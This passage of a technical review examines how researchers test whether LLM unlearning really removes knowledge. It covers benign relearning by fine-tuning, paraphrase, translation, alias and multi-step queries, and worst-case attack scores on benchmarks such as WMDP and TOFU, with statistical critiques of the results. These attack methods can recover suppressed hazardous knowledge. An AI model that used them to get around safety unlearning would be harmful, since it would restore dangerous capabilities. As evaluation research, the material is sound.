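| *Original* | 5.92 | |

These figures overstate how much hazardous knowledge came back. The unlearned models wrote garbled text, so a judge that rates answer quality will give higher scores for a return to fluent English alone. The results show that a few pages of public text can undo most of the visible effect of unlearning, but a control model would be needed to measure how much of the recovery is knowledge and how much is fluency.

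Hu and colleagues explain the effect with a small experiment. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on strings of common first names in which "Anthony Mark" recurred, then unlearned strings of male names until the model no longer produced the pair. They relearned only the part of each string up to "Anthony". The model became more likely to continue with "Mark", a word that never appeared in the relearning text. After 17 steps, it completed the pair every time if the strings had contained it seven times, 23% of the time if they had contained it three times, and never if they had contained it once. Most forget losses make each word less probable given the words before it but don't break the link between one word and the next, so relearning the first word can also bring back the one that follows.

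Deeb and Roger's study followed in October 2024, with a stricter idea of what counts as removal. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the weights should look the same whichever year was true. Writing $Y$ for the answer, $\theta$ for the weights and $U$ for the unlearning method, they require

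$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so they estimate it with an attack. They unlearn a body of independent facts, retrain the model on four-fifths of them (628) and test it on the remaining fifth (157). The facts used for retraining say nothing about the others, so a correct answer must come from the weights or from luck.

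They unlearned Llama 3 8B with gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, and kept only models that lost at most 5% of their retain-set accuracy. Unlearning used plain sentences, while retraining and scoring used multiple-choice questions. Three of the datasets held knowledge from pretraining: the years in which twentieth-century events happened, academic questions from MMLU and the filtered WMDP. After retraining, every unlearned model reached at least 88% of the accuracy of the original model given the same retraining. Stronger unlearning did not solve the problem. On the event dates, RMU models whose retain accuracy had dropped as low as 25% still scored highly on the forget set after retraining.

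That 88% is a plain ratio, which counts lucky guesses as recovery. Suppose the original model scored 80%. The unlearned one would then score 70.4%, and with the 25% chance level in place of a retrained model the recovered fraction would be

$$\rho = \frac{70.4 - 25}{80 - 25} = 0.83$$

The correction matters more for the fourth dataset, the random birth years, which the model had learned by fine-tuning. The ratio stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods. A model that had never seen the birth years reached as much as 31.2% after the same retraining. If the original scored close to 100%, a ratio of 35% means a recovered fraction of only about 0.06, so those two methods may have removed nearly all of what the model had learned about the birth years.

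Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse, and warn that benchmarks that rely on fine-tuned knowledge may make unlearning methods look more robust than they are. They tested only one dataset of this kind, and Hu and colleagues did recover fine-tuned facts from TOFU. Still, a method's resistance to relearning on TOFU or MUSE is weak evidence that it would resist relearning of pretrained knowledge.

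Their design is also limited because it needs facts that are independent of one another, and a skill such as programming doesn't divide into such facts. It can therefore test only the factual part of a claim about a capability.

### Sentence form and subject matter

After these studies, researchers asked which training text recovers the most forgotten knowledge. In 2025, Hu and others introduced BLUR, a benchmark that sorts relearning text by how close it is to the forgotten subject, and concluded that closer text recovers more. In February 2026, Yoon, Hong and colleagues reran the comparison in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* and found a flaw. BLUR trained for one pass over each text, and the texts differed in length, so some models received more updates than others. When every model was trained for the same number of steps and scored at its best step, most of the advantage of closer text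 disappeared. On the Harry Potter questions, even "Lorem ipsum" filler did about as well as passages about Harry Potter.

They propose that the form of the relearning sentences matters more than their subject, and they test this on TOFU. The scoring questions ask for an unlearned author's full name, given details such as the date and place of birth. One relearning set contains other questions about the unlearned authors, and the other contains questions asking for the full names of authors in the retain set.

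With all three unlearning methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, questions about other authors brought back more of the names than questions about the right authors did. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, questions about the right authors recovered nothing, while name questions about other authors restored names within a few updates. This happened even though many of the questions about the right authors contain the names that the model has to produce. Yoon and colleagues also tested both sets on a retrained model, whose score stayed at 0% at every check through 47 steps, so the names must have come from the unlearned models' weights.

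The cause appears to lie in what unlearning suppresses. A typical answer in this group begins with a stock phrase, "The full name of the author is", and ends with the name. Yoon and colleagues compared the model's average loss on the two parts:

$$\text{Loss ratio} = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{stock phrase}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{name}}}$$

The ratio rose as unlearning went on, which means the model was losing the stock phrase faster than the name. Training on other people's names restores the phrase, and the phrase then leads the model to the right name, just as "Anthony" led it to "Mark" earlier.

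Another result from Hu and colleagues fits this account better than their own explanation. They relearned the name model on several kinds of text and attributed the differences to relatedness. Lists of English women's names, which share the form of the forget set but not its content, recovered the pair 20% of the time. Japanese text ending in "Anthony", which contains the crucial word in the wrong setting, recovered it 9% of the time, the same rate as gibberish.

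The evidence is weaker outside TOFU. Yoon and colleagues score similarity by how many single-character edits turn one sentence into another, with 1 for identical strings. On this scale, the name questions about other authors score 0.45 against the target questions, and the other questions about the right authors score 0.23. In BLUR, all the texts score between 0.18 and 0.23, and differences that small in a character-based score can't explain much. The TOFU test is also small, since its forget set covers only ten authors.

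The training data should therefore include questions in the same form as the scoring questions but about other facts, since text about the forgotten subject is not necessarily the hardest test. TOFU's retain set already supplies such questions. A company that screens fine-tuning requests for forbidden subjects would let them through, so the test is also realistic.

Yoon and colleagues also propose a remedy: rewording the forget-set questions in many ways before unlearning. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the reworded questions, relearning recovered nothing, and the average retain-set score rose from 0.16 to 0.31. But they relearned with name questions in the original form, which no longer resembled the reworded forget set (similarity 0.22). A tester who knew about the rewording could reword the relearning questions to match.

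### In-domain and out-of-domain training

Fan and colleagues compared twelve unlearning methods on WMDP under two kinds of further training. For in-domain relearning, they trained each model on the biology papers in the forget set for 100 steps, with four examples per step. For out-of-domain fine-tuning, they trained for 250 steps, with 32 examples per step, on unrelated tasks: school mathematics (GSM8K), judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), and classifying the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2). Both used a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$.

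In-domain relearning generally did more damage to the unlearning, although it showed the model only 400 examples, compared with 8,000 for out-of-domain fine-tuning. Methods that reduce the probability of forget-set text, such as gradient difference and NPO, mostly withstood it better than RMU and related methods. The order could reverse under out-of-domain fine-tuning. The pattern is clearest in the results for a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, where the figures are shares of WMDP questions answered correctly.

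| Method | Before | Biology papers | Mathematics | Sentence pairs | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

Testing with only the first kind of training would favor NPO, while testing with only the second would favor RMU by a wide margin. For NPO, training on the sentence pairs reversed as much of the unlearning as training on the biology papers, so in-domain training is not always the more severe test.

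The NPO rise is the stronger evidence against removal, since none of the unrelated tasks teaches hazardous biology. A plausible explanation is that NPO disrupts the model's output broadly (this model scored 0 on school mathematics), and almost any ordinary training repairs it. RMU disturbs the model mainly on text like the forget set, so training on film reviews leaves the disturbance in place. Part of NPO's rise may reflect general biology that a retrained model would also know. But regaining the ability to pick answer letters can't by itself explain a score of 0.70, because chance is 0.25.

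RMU's 0.79 is harder to interpret because Fan and colleagues did not give a control model the same training on the biology papers. They can conclude that relearning reversed RMU's unlearning more than NPO's under identical conditions, but not how much of the 0.79 comes from knowledge that remained after unlearning.

### Methods built to resist relearning

In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) present JensUn, which trains the model to answer forget-set questions with "No idea" and to match the original model's predictions elsewhere. Both parts of the loss use the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with average $M$, this is

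$$\text{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M)$$

Unlike the KL divergence, the forget loss has an upper limit, and its gradient is small at the start of unlearning. If the model gives the first word of the refusal a probability of 0.01, the gradient with respect to the output scores has a total size of about 0.05, against 1.98 for a KL loss. Singh and colleagues say this is why the model can undergo long unlearning without damage.

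They tested it on 100 questions about five lesser-known historical events, which Llama 3.2 3B already knew from pretraining. A question counts as remembered if the model answers any of its many rewordings correctly. The original model scores 76% on this strict measure. To test relearning, they trained each unlearned model further on unrelated data and, separately, on the retain set. They call the second test "adversarial", although it adds no forget-set facts and is benign in the sense used here.

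| Method and length of unlearning | Before | Unrelated data | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference, 200 steps | 2% | 51% | 53% |
| Gradient difference, 400 steps | 1% | 48% | 53% |
| RMU, 200 steps | 12% | 14% | 24% |
| RMU, 400 steps | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| JensUn, 200 steps | 0% | 3% | 23% |
| JensUn, 400 steps | 1% | 3% | 3% |

The JensUn model that resists both tests had 400 steps of unlearning. With 200 steps, relearning on the retain set raised it to 23%, about where RMU ended up. Relearning on unrelated data raised RMU by only two or three points, the same as JensUn, and RMU differs mainly in having forgotten less to begin with. The resistance therefore applies to the 400-step model, and a developer who runs JensUn for half as long can't claim it.

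The retain-set test was demanding by the standard of Yoon and colleagues, because Singh and colleagues had asked for retain questions in the same style as the forget questions. The results of Singh and colleagues also suggest that rewording is not a complete remedy. All the methods in the table unlearned from five rewordings of each question, and gradient difference still went from 2% to 53%. Those rewordings may have varied sentence form less than the ones Yoon and colleagues made.

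In a stronger test, the JensUn model was trained on the forget-set questions for two of the five events and scored on the other three. It answered 3 of 60 questions (5%) correctly after 200 steps and 9 (15%) after 1,000. If a model without the knowledge would score near zero and the original would stay at 76%, the recovered fractions are about 0.07 and 0.20. With 60 questions, an observed 15% is compatible with a true rate of about 8% to 26%. In another test, a model that had unlearned only the Salem witch trials was retrained on 2, 5 or 10 of the 20 questions, and it recovered at most one of the remaining answers.

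These are good results for pretrained knowledge, where Deeb and Roger's attack had recovered almost everything. They are also unexpected, because JensUn trains the model to give a fixed refusal, and Yoon and colleagues found that training to refuse was far more vulnerable to relearning than the other methods they tested. The longer training may explain the difference, but the rise from 3 answers to 9 suggests that some of the knowledge remains in the model.

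Three other designs change how the model unlearns so that later training is less likely to undo it. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) looks for weights around which the forget loss stays low:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} \ell_f(\theta + \epsilon)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is any small shift of the weights and $\rho$ is its largest permitted size. If relearning moves the weights by less than $\rho$, the forgetting should hold. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) adds a second dataset to unlearning, with a term meant to keep the forgetting stable when the model later trains on other tasks. Tampering attack resistance (TAR) builds on RMU and simulates fine-tuning attacks during unlearning.

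In the tests by Fan and colleagues, NPO with SAM, NPO with IRM, and TAR all held up better than methods without such protection, under both kinds of training. A fourth design, which adds adversarial changes to RMU's hidden states, brought no consistent gain. But several things weaken the good results:

- Fan and colleagues trained at one learning rate. SAM protects a neighbourhood of limited size, and a higher rate or a longer run may simply leave it. Singh and colleagues describe SAM as a partial remedy.
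- The second dataset for IRM was GSM8K, which is also one of the three out-of-domain tests. Only the other two tasks show whether the protection extends to unfamiliar data.
- TAR damaged the model's written answers much more than plain RMU did, and its entailment score of 0.00 on the forget set may partly reflect that damage. According to Deeb and Roger, the study that introduced TAR had itself shown that low-rank fine-tuning defeats it.

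### How a weak attack produces a pass

A developer wants a method that leaves little for the best possible attack to find. Deeb and Roger write this as

$$U^* = \arg\min_U \max_{\text{attack}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Accuracy}_V(\text{attack}_T(U(\theta)))\big]$$

where $T$ is the group of facts the attacker can train on and $V$ is the group used for scoring. The maximum covers all attacks, and a tester can only try some of them. Whatever a test recovers is therefore a lower limit on what is there, and a badly chosen attack can put that limit at zero.

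The learning rate is the easiest setting to get wrong. An unlearned model will pass the test if the rate is too low to change its weights much, or so high that training damages the model and it can't answer. Deeb and Roger tried six rates, each double the last, for six passes over the data. They had to search more widely for RepNoise, a method designed to make harmful fine-tuning fail. They then fine-tuned weights supplied by RepNoise's developers to an accuracy as good as they got from fine-tuning the original model.

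A sweep should run from a learning rate that changes almost nothing to one that clearly hurts the retain score. If recovery peaks at either end of the range, the tester should extend it. Rates don't carry over from one set-up to another, because different optimisers turn the same rate into steps of different sizes and low-rank updates usually need a higher rate. Yoon and colleagues found that low-rank relearning restored forgotten names faster than training all the weights. But they used a rate of $10^{-4}$ for low-rank relearning and $2 \times 10^{-6}$ for full training, so the fiftyfold difference in rate could explain the result just as well as the type of update.

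Other settings can hide knowledge in the same way:

- *Steps.* Recovery can peak early and then decline, as Hu and colleagues saw on TOFU, so a single reading at the end may miss it.
- *Layers.* RMU alters only chosen layers, and Hu and colleagues recovered much more when they knew which ones.
- *Measure.* They could also bring back an RMU model's multiple-choice answers but not its ability to complete sentences.
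- *Training loss.* Deeb and Roger recovered most when the model trained on the whole question with its answer, compared with the answer alone or just its letter.

Searching many settings can instead overstate recovery, because the best of many runs will score well partly by luck. On the random birth years, the control model, which had no knowledge of them, reached 31.2% at its best setting, six points above the 25% expected by chance. Comparing an unlearned model's best run with 25% could therefore show six points of recovery even if the model retained no knowledge. To avoid this, the tester can either put the control through the same sweep and choose its best run in the same way, or choose the settings on one group of held-out facts and report the score on another.

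Running the attack on a model that certainly still has the knowledge also helps. Deeb and Roger built one by training only the first half of Llama 3's layers on the random birth years, until it reached 98% accuracy. They then froze those layers and applied unlearning only to the second half, so it could not change the layers that had learned the facts. Accuracy on the birth years targeted for unlearning fell to 35%, but was still 82% on other people's. Relearning some of the targeted birth years raised accuracy on the rest of them to 83%. If an attack failed to recover the facts from this model, it would be too weak to show that any other model had lost its knowledge.

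Even a well-tuned attack relies on the assumption that unlearning hides many facts in the same way, so that uncovering some uncovers the rest. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that a method could hide each fact in a different part of the network, in which case training on one group of facts might never reveal the other.

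## Testing with rephrased and indirect questions

Someone who can only query a model can't quantize it or train it further, but can ask for the same fact in another way. Rephrasing the question usually adds little information, though the new question may be easier or harder than the old one for reasons unrelated to unlearning.

Sigrun Halvane is an invented author like those in TOFU. She was born in Bergen, wrote the novel *The Salt Ledger* and also publishes as S. H. Thorne. After unlearning, the model no longer answers "In which city was Sigrun Halvane born?" The table lists other ways to ask about her birthplace, roughly in order of distance from that question.

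| Change | Example | What a correct answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Which city does Sigrun Halvane come from? | Unlearning acted on the wording of the training questions |
| Translation | ¿En qué ciudad nació Sigrun Halvane? | It acted on English text more than on the fact |
| New answer format | Sigrun Halvane was born in the city of ___. | It changed replies to questions but not other uses of the fact |
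| Added examples | Five answered questions about rivers, then the original question | The model had stopped answering, whether or not it still knew |
| Alias or description | Where was S. H. Thorne born? | The suppression depends on the name |
| Several steps | In which country was the author of *The Salt Ledger* born? | The model can still use the fact, or can infer it from others |

The last column applies only if the original model can answer the new version and the retrained model can't, and neither is certain. The original model may give Halvane's birthplace when the question uses her name but fail when it uses her pen name, in which case the unlearned model's failure is no evidence of forgetting. The retrained model may guess Norway because the name looks Norwegian. All three models should therefore answer every version.

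### Paraphrase and translation

A model that still gives the answer when the question is simply paraphrased has learned little more than to avoid certain strings. Wang, Jing and colleagues, in *Erasing Without Remembering*, tested 15 unlearning methods on three datasets and found that models still recalled paraphrased answers. They also reversed the relation, which in the example would mean asking which author was born in Bergen.

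Paraphrases don't always change which method looks best. *BLADE* (2026) reports that paraphrased and restructured TOFU questions left its ranking of methods consistent with the standard one. Its combined score includes model utility, which does not depend on the rewording, so some agreement was likely. The ranking could also stay stable even if every method leaked more on the reworded questions.

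Results on translation disagree sharply. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) asked four unlearned models 40 TOFU questions about two authors, each in seven languages. They report leakage of 2.95%, which would be 33 of 1,120 answers. When a second model kept rewriting the prompts to extract the answers, the same four models leaked in 72.8% to 84.3% of cases, close to the original model's 87.5%.

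These figures are not comparable. In the multilingual test, an answer counts as a leak if its word overlap with the reference is above 0.3. A correct reply in Hindi or Japanese shares almost no words with an English reference, so this measure will miss most leaks unless someone translates the replies first. The test also needs the original model as a control, because that model learned about the invented authors from English text and may be unable to describe them in Arabic.

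The high figures may instead overstate leakage. An answer counts as a leak if a judge model scores it above 0.2, and Gupta and colleagues found that the judge's scores correlate with word overlap at 0.92. A Llama 2 model that had never seen the TOFU authors scored 0.36 on a similar overlap measure. If the judge's scale is similar, a retrained model would often exceed 0.2 too, and much of the reported leakage would be fluent guessing. When Gupta and colleagues checked ten answers by hand, they agreed with the automatic verdict on seven.

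Ju, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning*, translated the WMDP questions into Chinese, Spanish and Russian to test their method, NSRU. NSRU trains a model to give a prepared safe reply and restricts weight changes to directions that matter little for the retain set. On the biology questions, the unlearned model scored between 24.43% and 24.67% in the three translations, compared with about 27% in English.

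A score of 24.67% on this test is suspicious. It corresponds to 314 of the 1,273 biology questions, and the NPO and RMU models in the same study also scored exactly 24.67% in English. Those two models were badly damaged, scoring only about 23% on MMLU, which is below chance. The most likely explanation is that they give the same letter every time and that this letter is correct for 314 questions. If the NSRU model does the same in other languages, it passes because of how it handles the translated prompt, and its score doesn't show what knowledge the model retains. Publishing how often a model gives each letter would show whether this is happening.

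### New answer formats

ReLU is a test suite that converts TOFU questions into other formats. In a *cloze* question, the model fills a gap in a sentence, and the score is the probability it gives to the right word or phrase. In an *odd one out* question, it picks the item that doesn't belong. Ju and colleagues used these formats to compare NSRU with five other methods after the model had unlearned ten authors.

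| Method | Forget set, cloze | Forget set, odd one out | Retain set, cloze | Retain set, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0.33 | about 0 | 0.27 |
| Gradient difference | 0 | 0.35 | about 0 | 0.26 |
| NPO | 0.0050 | 0.25 | 0.017 | 0.39 |
| RMU | 0.0014 | 0.28 | 0.0056 | 0.24 |
| NSRU | 0.00001 | 0.21 | 0.088 | 0.56 |

On cloze questions, the NPO model gives the right answer a probability of 0.0050 for authors it should forget and 0.017 for authors it should remember, so the forget-set score is about 30% of the retain-set score. Cloze probabilities are low in general, and a tester who looks only at the forget set could mistake a hard format for successful unlearning. For NSRU, the gap between the two sets is very large, so its suppression does extend to this format. However, a retrained model would probably give plausible answers a probability above 0.00001, so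 NSRU may have over-forgotten.

The odd-one-out column is harder to interpret. The two highest scores, 0.33 and 0.35, belong to models that gradient ascent and gradient difference had damaged so badly that they had no measurable ability to answer ordinary questions about the retain set. Those scores can't come from surviving knowledge of the forgotten authors, so differences of this size between the other methods mean little, including NSRU's apparent lead.

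### Willingness to answer and knowledge

A model can score below chance on multiple-choice questions by declining to pick a letter or writing something else. Anything that makes it answer again raises the score, even if it then guesses. The two effects can be separated because

$$\text{score} = \text{share answered} \times \text{accuracy when answering}$$

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, report both the score and the accuracy, so the share can be calculated by division. They made Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter chat model, and Llama 3 8B unlearn either biology as a whole, using Wikipedia articles, or the WMDP subjects. They used two methods, RMU and LLMU, the second of which is a form of gradient ascent that penalizes departures from the original model on retain text. They then tested the models with translations, rewordings and prompts that included five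 answered questions from another subject, and reported the most effective test for each model.

| Model and most effective test | Score | Accuracy when answering | Implied share answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr with LLMU, biology, five physics examples | 0.074 → 0.259 | 0.472 → 0.535 | 16% → 48% |
| Zephyr with RMU, biology, Telugu | 0.097 → 0.298 | 0.386 → 0.312 | 25% → 96% |
| Llama with LLMU, WMDP biology, Hindi | 0.030 → 0.374 | 0.594 → 0.486 | 5% → 77% |
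| Llama with LLMU, WMDP cybersecurity, Farsi | 0.010 → 0.178 | 0.514 → 0.468 | 2% → 38% |

In the first row, high-school physics examples more than tripled the biology score, mostly because the model answered three times as many questions. If its accuracy on the questions it answered had stayed at 0.472, the score would still have reached 0.228, which accounts for 83% of the rise. The model's accuracy without the physics examples is better evidence that it retained biology. It got 47% of the questions it answered right, while a model that had lost the subject should get about 25%.

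The second row shows that a score can rise a lot even when the model reveals almost no knowledge. In Telugu the model answered nearly every question, and its accuracy on the questions it answered fell to 0.312. Guessing on every question would have scored 0.25, more than double the starting score of 0.097. The original Zephyr may also do badly in Telugu, so we need its score in that language to tell how much of its above-chance accuracy the unlearned model recovered.

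The choice of models adds to this effect. Doshi and Stickland looked for checkpoints that scored below 20% on the unlearning test while keeping reasonable general ability. A model that answers every question is very unlikely to score that low, so the rule favoured models that often fail to answer. Their headline figure, a rise of 1,750%, comes from a model that initially answered about one question in fifty.

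Comparing only the probabilities of the four letters forces a choice, which removes the problem. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) measured their models' multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP++, their extension of WMDP, and found that adding examples usually recovered nothing. Many of the models fell to 24.67% on the biology questions and 25% on a second set of 100 questions, as they would if the examples made them choose the same letter every time.

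The exception was a Zephyr model unlearned with ELM. Its accuracy on the hazardous questions rose from 0.27 to 0.56 when it was given example questions from ordinary school and college biology, while the original model scored 0.64 with the same examples. Using chance accuracy (0.25) as the baseline instead of a retrained model's accuracy, the recovered fraction is 0.31/0.39, or 0.80. The school and college questions don't contain the answers to the hazardous ones, so the model must have had most of this knowledge already.

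Examples closer to the hazardous material worked less well. Safe questions on neighbouring topics brought the ELM model to 0.47, and questions from the hazardous test itself brought it to only 0.40. This may be because ELM responds to signs of the forbidden subject, so examples containing many of them set off the suppression again. Testers should therefore include examples from unrelated subjects. These are also the least likely to supply the answers, a risk Feng and colleagues had warned about.

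### Aliases and descriptions

Most unlearning data name the person to be forgotten, so the next step in testing is to leave the name out. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) lists several ways to do this, including using an alias, a description, a clue about someone related to the person, or a sentence with the name masked.

*ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) describes a person without naming them and asks which of several other facts is about the same person. These questions are hard even before unlearning. On little-known actors, GPT-5.4 scored about 21 percentage points lower than when the question included the name. The unlearning test uses only questions that the original model answered correctly.

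Qwen3-8B writes out its reasoning before it answers. After unlearning with NPO and a KL penalty, it still answered 64.9% of indirect questions about the forgotten people correctly, and the supposedly forgotten name appeared in its reasoning in 92% of cases. On direct questions, which name the person, the word overlap of its answers had fallen from 0.31 to 0.11, so a test using only those questions would have suggested substantial forgetting. When a model writes out its reasoning, testers should search that text as well as the final answer.

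The 64.9% is less striking because the model scored 75.8% on retained knowledge, which had also started at 100%. General damage to the model could account for much of the apparent forgetting, and without a retrained model, nobody knows how many answers came from elimination. The results for gradient ascent and gradient difference are even weaker evidence, because overlap on direct questions only fell to 0.27 and 0.28, leaving little forgetting for the descriptions to undo.

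### Questions that need several steps

Shah, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Unlearning Mirage*, build their questions from what the original model knows. They ask it about a person, break its replies into simple facts, and repeat this for each new name that comes up. They then link these facts to form questions such as "Who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance?" (Stephen King). They put a question to the unlearned model only if the original model can answer it.

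In a test of 12 unlearning methods on Llama 3.1 8B, with the people in RWKU as targets, the unlearned models correctly answered an average of 20.1% of one-step questions, 27.0% of two-step questions and 33.9% of three-step questions. Accuracy rose with the number of steps for every method. The original model's accuracy fell from 98.6% to 84.1% over the same range, so the unlearned models' accuracy doubled as a share of the original's, from 20% to 40%.

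Replacing names in the two-step questions with aliases raised accuracy by another 2.4 percentage points on average, with increases of 1.2 to 5.2 points across methods. Shah and colleagues sampled 100 queries of each kind. At an accuracy of 27%, a single sample of 100 has a standard error of 4.4 points, so a 2.4-point rise for one method could easily be chance. Accuracy rose for all 12 methods, which makes chance less likely, but the methods were tested on the same questions, so they are not 12 independent trials.

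This method suits famous people better than specialist knowledge. Shah and colleagues found that models answer inconsistently when prompted to generate expert knowledge of the kind in WMDP. Their procedure reproduced about 78% of the questions in RWKU and 66% of those in TOFU, so it can also miss knowledge in the model. It has to run on the original model, which an outside auditor may not have.

Adding steps does not always bring back more. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, sorted multi-step questions by their logic and measured the share of the original model's accuracy that unlearning removed:

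$$\text{share lost} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy of unlearned model}}{\text{accuracy of original model}}$$

The table gives this share as a percentage for two methods on Llama 3.1 8B. The examples apply the same logic to Halvane, adding a second invented author and a few other invented details where the format requires them.

| Structure | Example | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | In which city was Halvane born? | 71.9 | 22.0 |
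| Chain | In which country was Halvane born? | 60.6 | 33.0 |
| Rule applied to a case | A festival invites every author born in Bergen. Does it invite Halvane? | 63.0 | 6.8 |
| Alias | In which city was S. H. Thorne born? | 59.9 | 81.6 |
| Shared property | Which birthplace do Halvane and Tomas Rehn have in common? | 44.3 | 87.9 |
| Elimination | Apart from Oslo and Trieste, in which city has Halvane lived? | 31.4 | 81.3 |
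| Backward inference | An anthology takes only authors born outside Norway. Could it include Halvane? | 26.8 | 10.6 |

NPO looks fairly effective on direct questions but weak on questions that require elimination or backward inference. RMU left 78% of the original model's accuracy on direct questions, yet the model failed most questions involving aliases, shared properties or elimination. Those failures can't be evidence of removal, because the facts were mostly still available. An indirect question is only a useful test of forgetting if the model could otherwise work through it, which testers can check with matching questions about the retain set.

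Qian and colleagues tested six methods on three models, and chain questions showed a greater loss than direct ones in 8 of the 18 cases. That conflicts with the steady rise in surviving knowledge that Shah and colleagues found. The position of the forgotten fact may explain part of the difference. In the Jack Torrance example, the chain leads to the forgotten person. Qian and colleagues put the forgotten fact in the middle of the chain. For example, they ask on which continent a man held citizenship when the fact to forget is that he was French, so the model has to recall France before it can get to Europe.

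That example is also easy to guess, since there are far fewer continents than countries and the man's name, Louis Joseph, hints at the answer. Qian and colleagues used one language model to break each question back into its single facts and another to check that it had only one possible answer. Neither check catches questions that a model could guess without knowing the fact, but testing them on a model retrained without that fact would.

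Guessing is a special case of inference from knowledge the model was supposed to keep. Suppose one part of the retain set states that Halvane set *The Salt Ledger* in the city of her birth, and another states that the novel takes place in Bergen. A capable model can still infer that she was born in Bergen, however thoroughly the direct fact was unlearned. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) report in *Do LLMs Really Forget? Evaluating Unlearning with Knowledge Correlation and Confidence Awareness* that related facts can substantially weaken unlearning even when the model holds them with low confidence.

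A retrained model could draw the same inference, so such an answer is evidence against a claim that the model can't reveal the fact, but not against a claim about records. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* makes the related point that the retain set determines what is left to forget, and its test, SUITE, marks that boundary in fine detail. SUITE also uses only direct and reversed questions for training, not the multi-step ones.

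### The worst case and the questions next door

WMDP++ adds a worst-case score to the original benchmark, defined as the highest accuracy under any of three attacks. It also adds safe expert-level questions close to the hazardous topics, 100 for biology and 100 for cybersecurity, which Diamant and colleagues call boundary questions. The table gives the biology results as percentages.

| Model | Asked directly | Worst case | MMLU | Boundary questions |
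|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 69 | – | 60 | 100 |
| RMU | 25 | 28 | 40 | 26 |
| SimNPO | 26 | 60 | 37 | 29 |
| ELM | 33 | 49 | 54 | 48 |
| Zephyr 7B, original | 66 | – | 59 | 98 |
| RMU | 32 | 36 | 58 | 47 |
| SimNPO | 46 | 41 | 47 | 67 |
| ELM | 27 | 54 | 53 | 28 |

On Llama, RMU and SimNPO score almost the same on direct questions, but their worst-case scores are 32 points apart. Diamant and colleagues conclude that RMU's unlearning is much more robust. But the RMU model's score on safe biology fell from 100% to 26%, and its MMLU score fell by a third, so damage to the model may explain much of the apparent robustness. Zephyr is a fairer test of RMU, because the weights came from the method's developers and the MMLU score hardly changed. Its worst-case score was 36%, still well below the others, but its boundary score had halved.

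GPT-5.2 wrote the boundary questions. A human expert checked the cybersecurity set, but only language models checked the biology set. An eight-billion-parameter model got all 100 biology questions right, compared with 60% on MMLU, which suggests that the biology questions are easier than intended or contain clues to the answer. If anything, this makes the drop to 26% worse. With 100 questions, that score is compatible with a true rate of about 18% to 35%, a range that includes chance.

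SimNPO's 60% came from an automated prompt search that uses the model's gradients, so the attacker needs the weights. Two attacks that use only conversation got no more than 25% from the same model. The 60% therefore has little bearing on claims about ordinary use of a hosted model. It matters more for claims that the knowledge was removed, though some of the gain from this kind of search may come from the prompt itself. Gradient search isn't always the stronger attack. On Zephyr with ELM, it reached 49%, while a conversational attack reached 54%.

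The published worst-case score is the maximum over the attacks only, so it can be lower than the model's score when asked directly. This happened for Zephyr with SimNPO, where every attack made the answers worse. Its published worst case is 41.4%, but it scored 45.6% on the ordinary question. The maximum has to include the ordinary question and the milder tests too, since about five harmless examples brought Zephyr with ELM to 55.8%, above its published worst case of 54.1%.

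### How the maximum drifts upward

Taking the highest of many scores exaggerates recovery even if the model knows nothing. On $n$ four-choice questions, pure guessing gives a score with standard error

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{n}}$$

This is 1.2 percentage points for the 1,273 WMDP biology questions, 4.3 for 100 questions and 6.8 for 40. If a tester tries $k$ versions of the test and the scores vary independently, the expected maximum is about

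$$0.25 + e_k \times \text{SE}$$

where $e_k$ is the average of the largest of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.16 for 5 draws, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100.

| Versions tried | 1,273 questions | 100 questions | 40 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 5 | 26.4% | 30.0% | 33.0% |
| 20 | 27.3% | 33.1% | 37.8% |
| 100 | 28.0% | 35.9% | 42.2% |

SimNPO's 60% is 29 standard errors above chance, too far to be luck. RMU's 28.1% on Llama is 2.6 standard errors above chance. A model that guessed would score that high at least once in four attempts (the direct question and three attacks) about 2% of the time. But a prompt search tries many candidates, and if it chooses among them by their scores on the test questions, there are far more than four attempts. The best of 100 random attempts would average 28.0%, almost the same as RMU's score.

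In practice the drift is smaller than in the table, because the versions share the same questions and their scores tend to rise and fall together. If every pair of scores has correlation $r$, the excess over 25% is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-r}$. With $r = 0.5$, the best of 20 versions on 100 questions averages 30.7% instead of 33.1%. A model that always picks the same letter shows no drift, because it gets the same score on every version.

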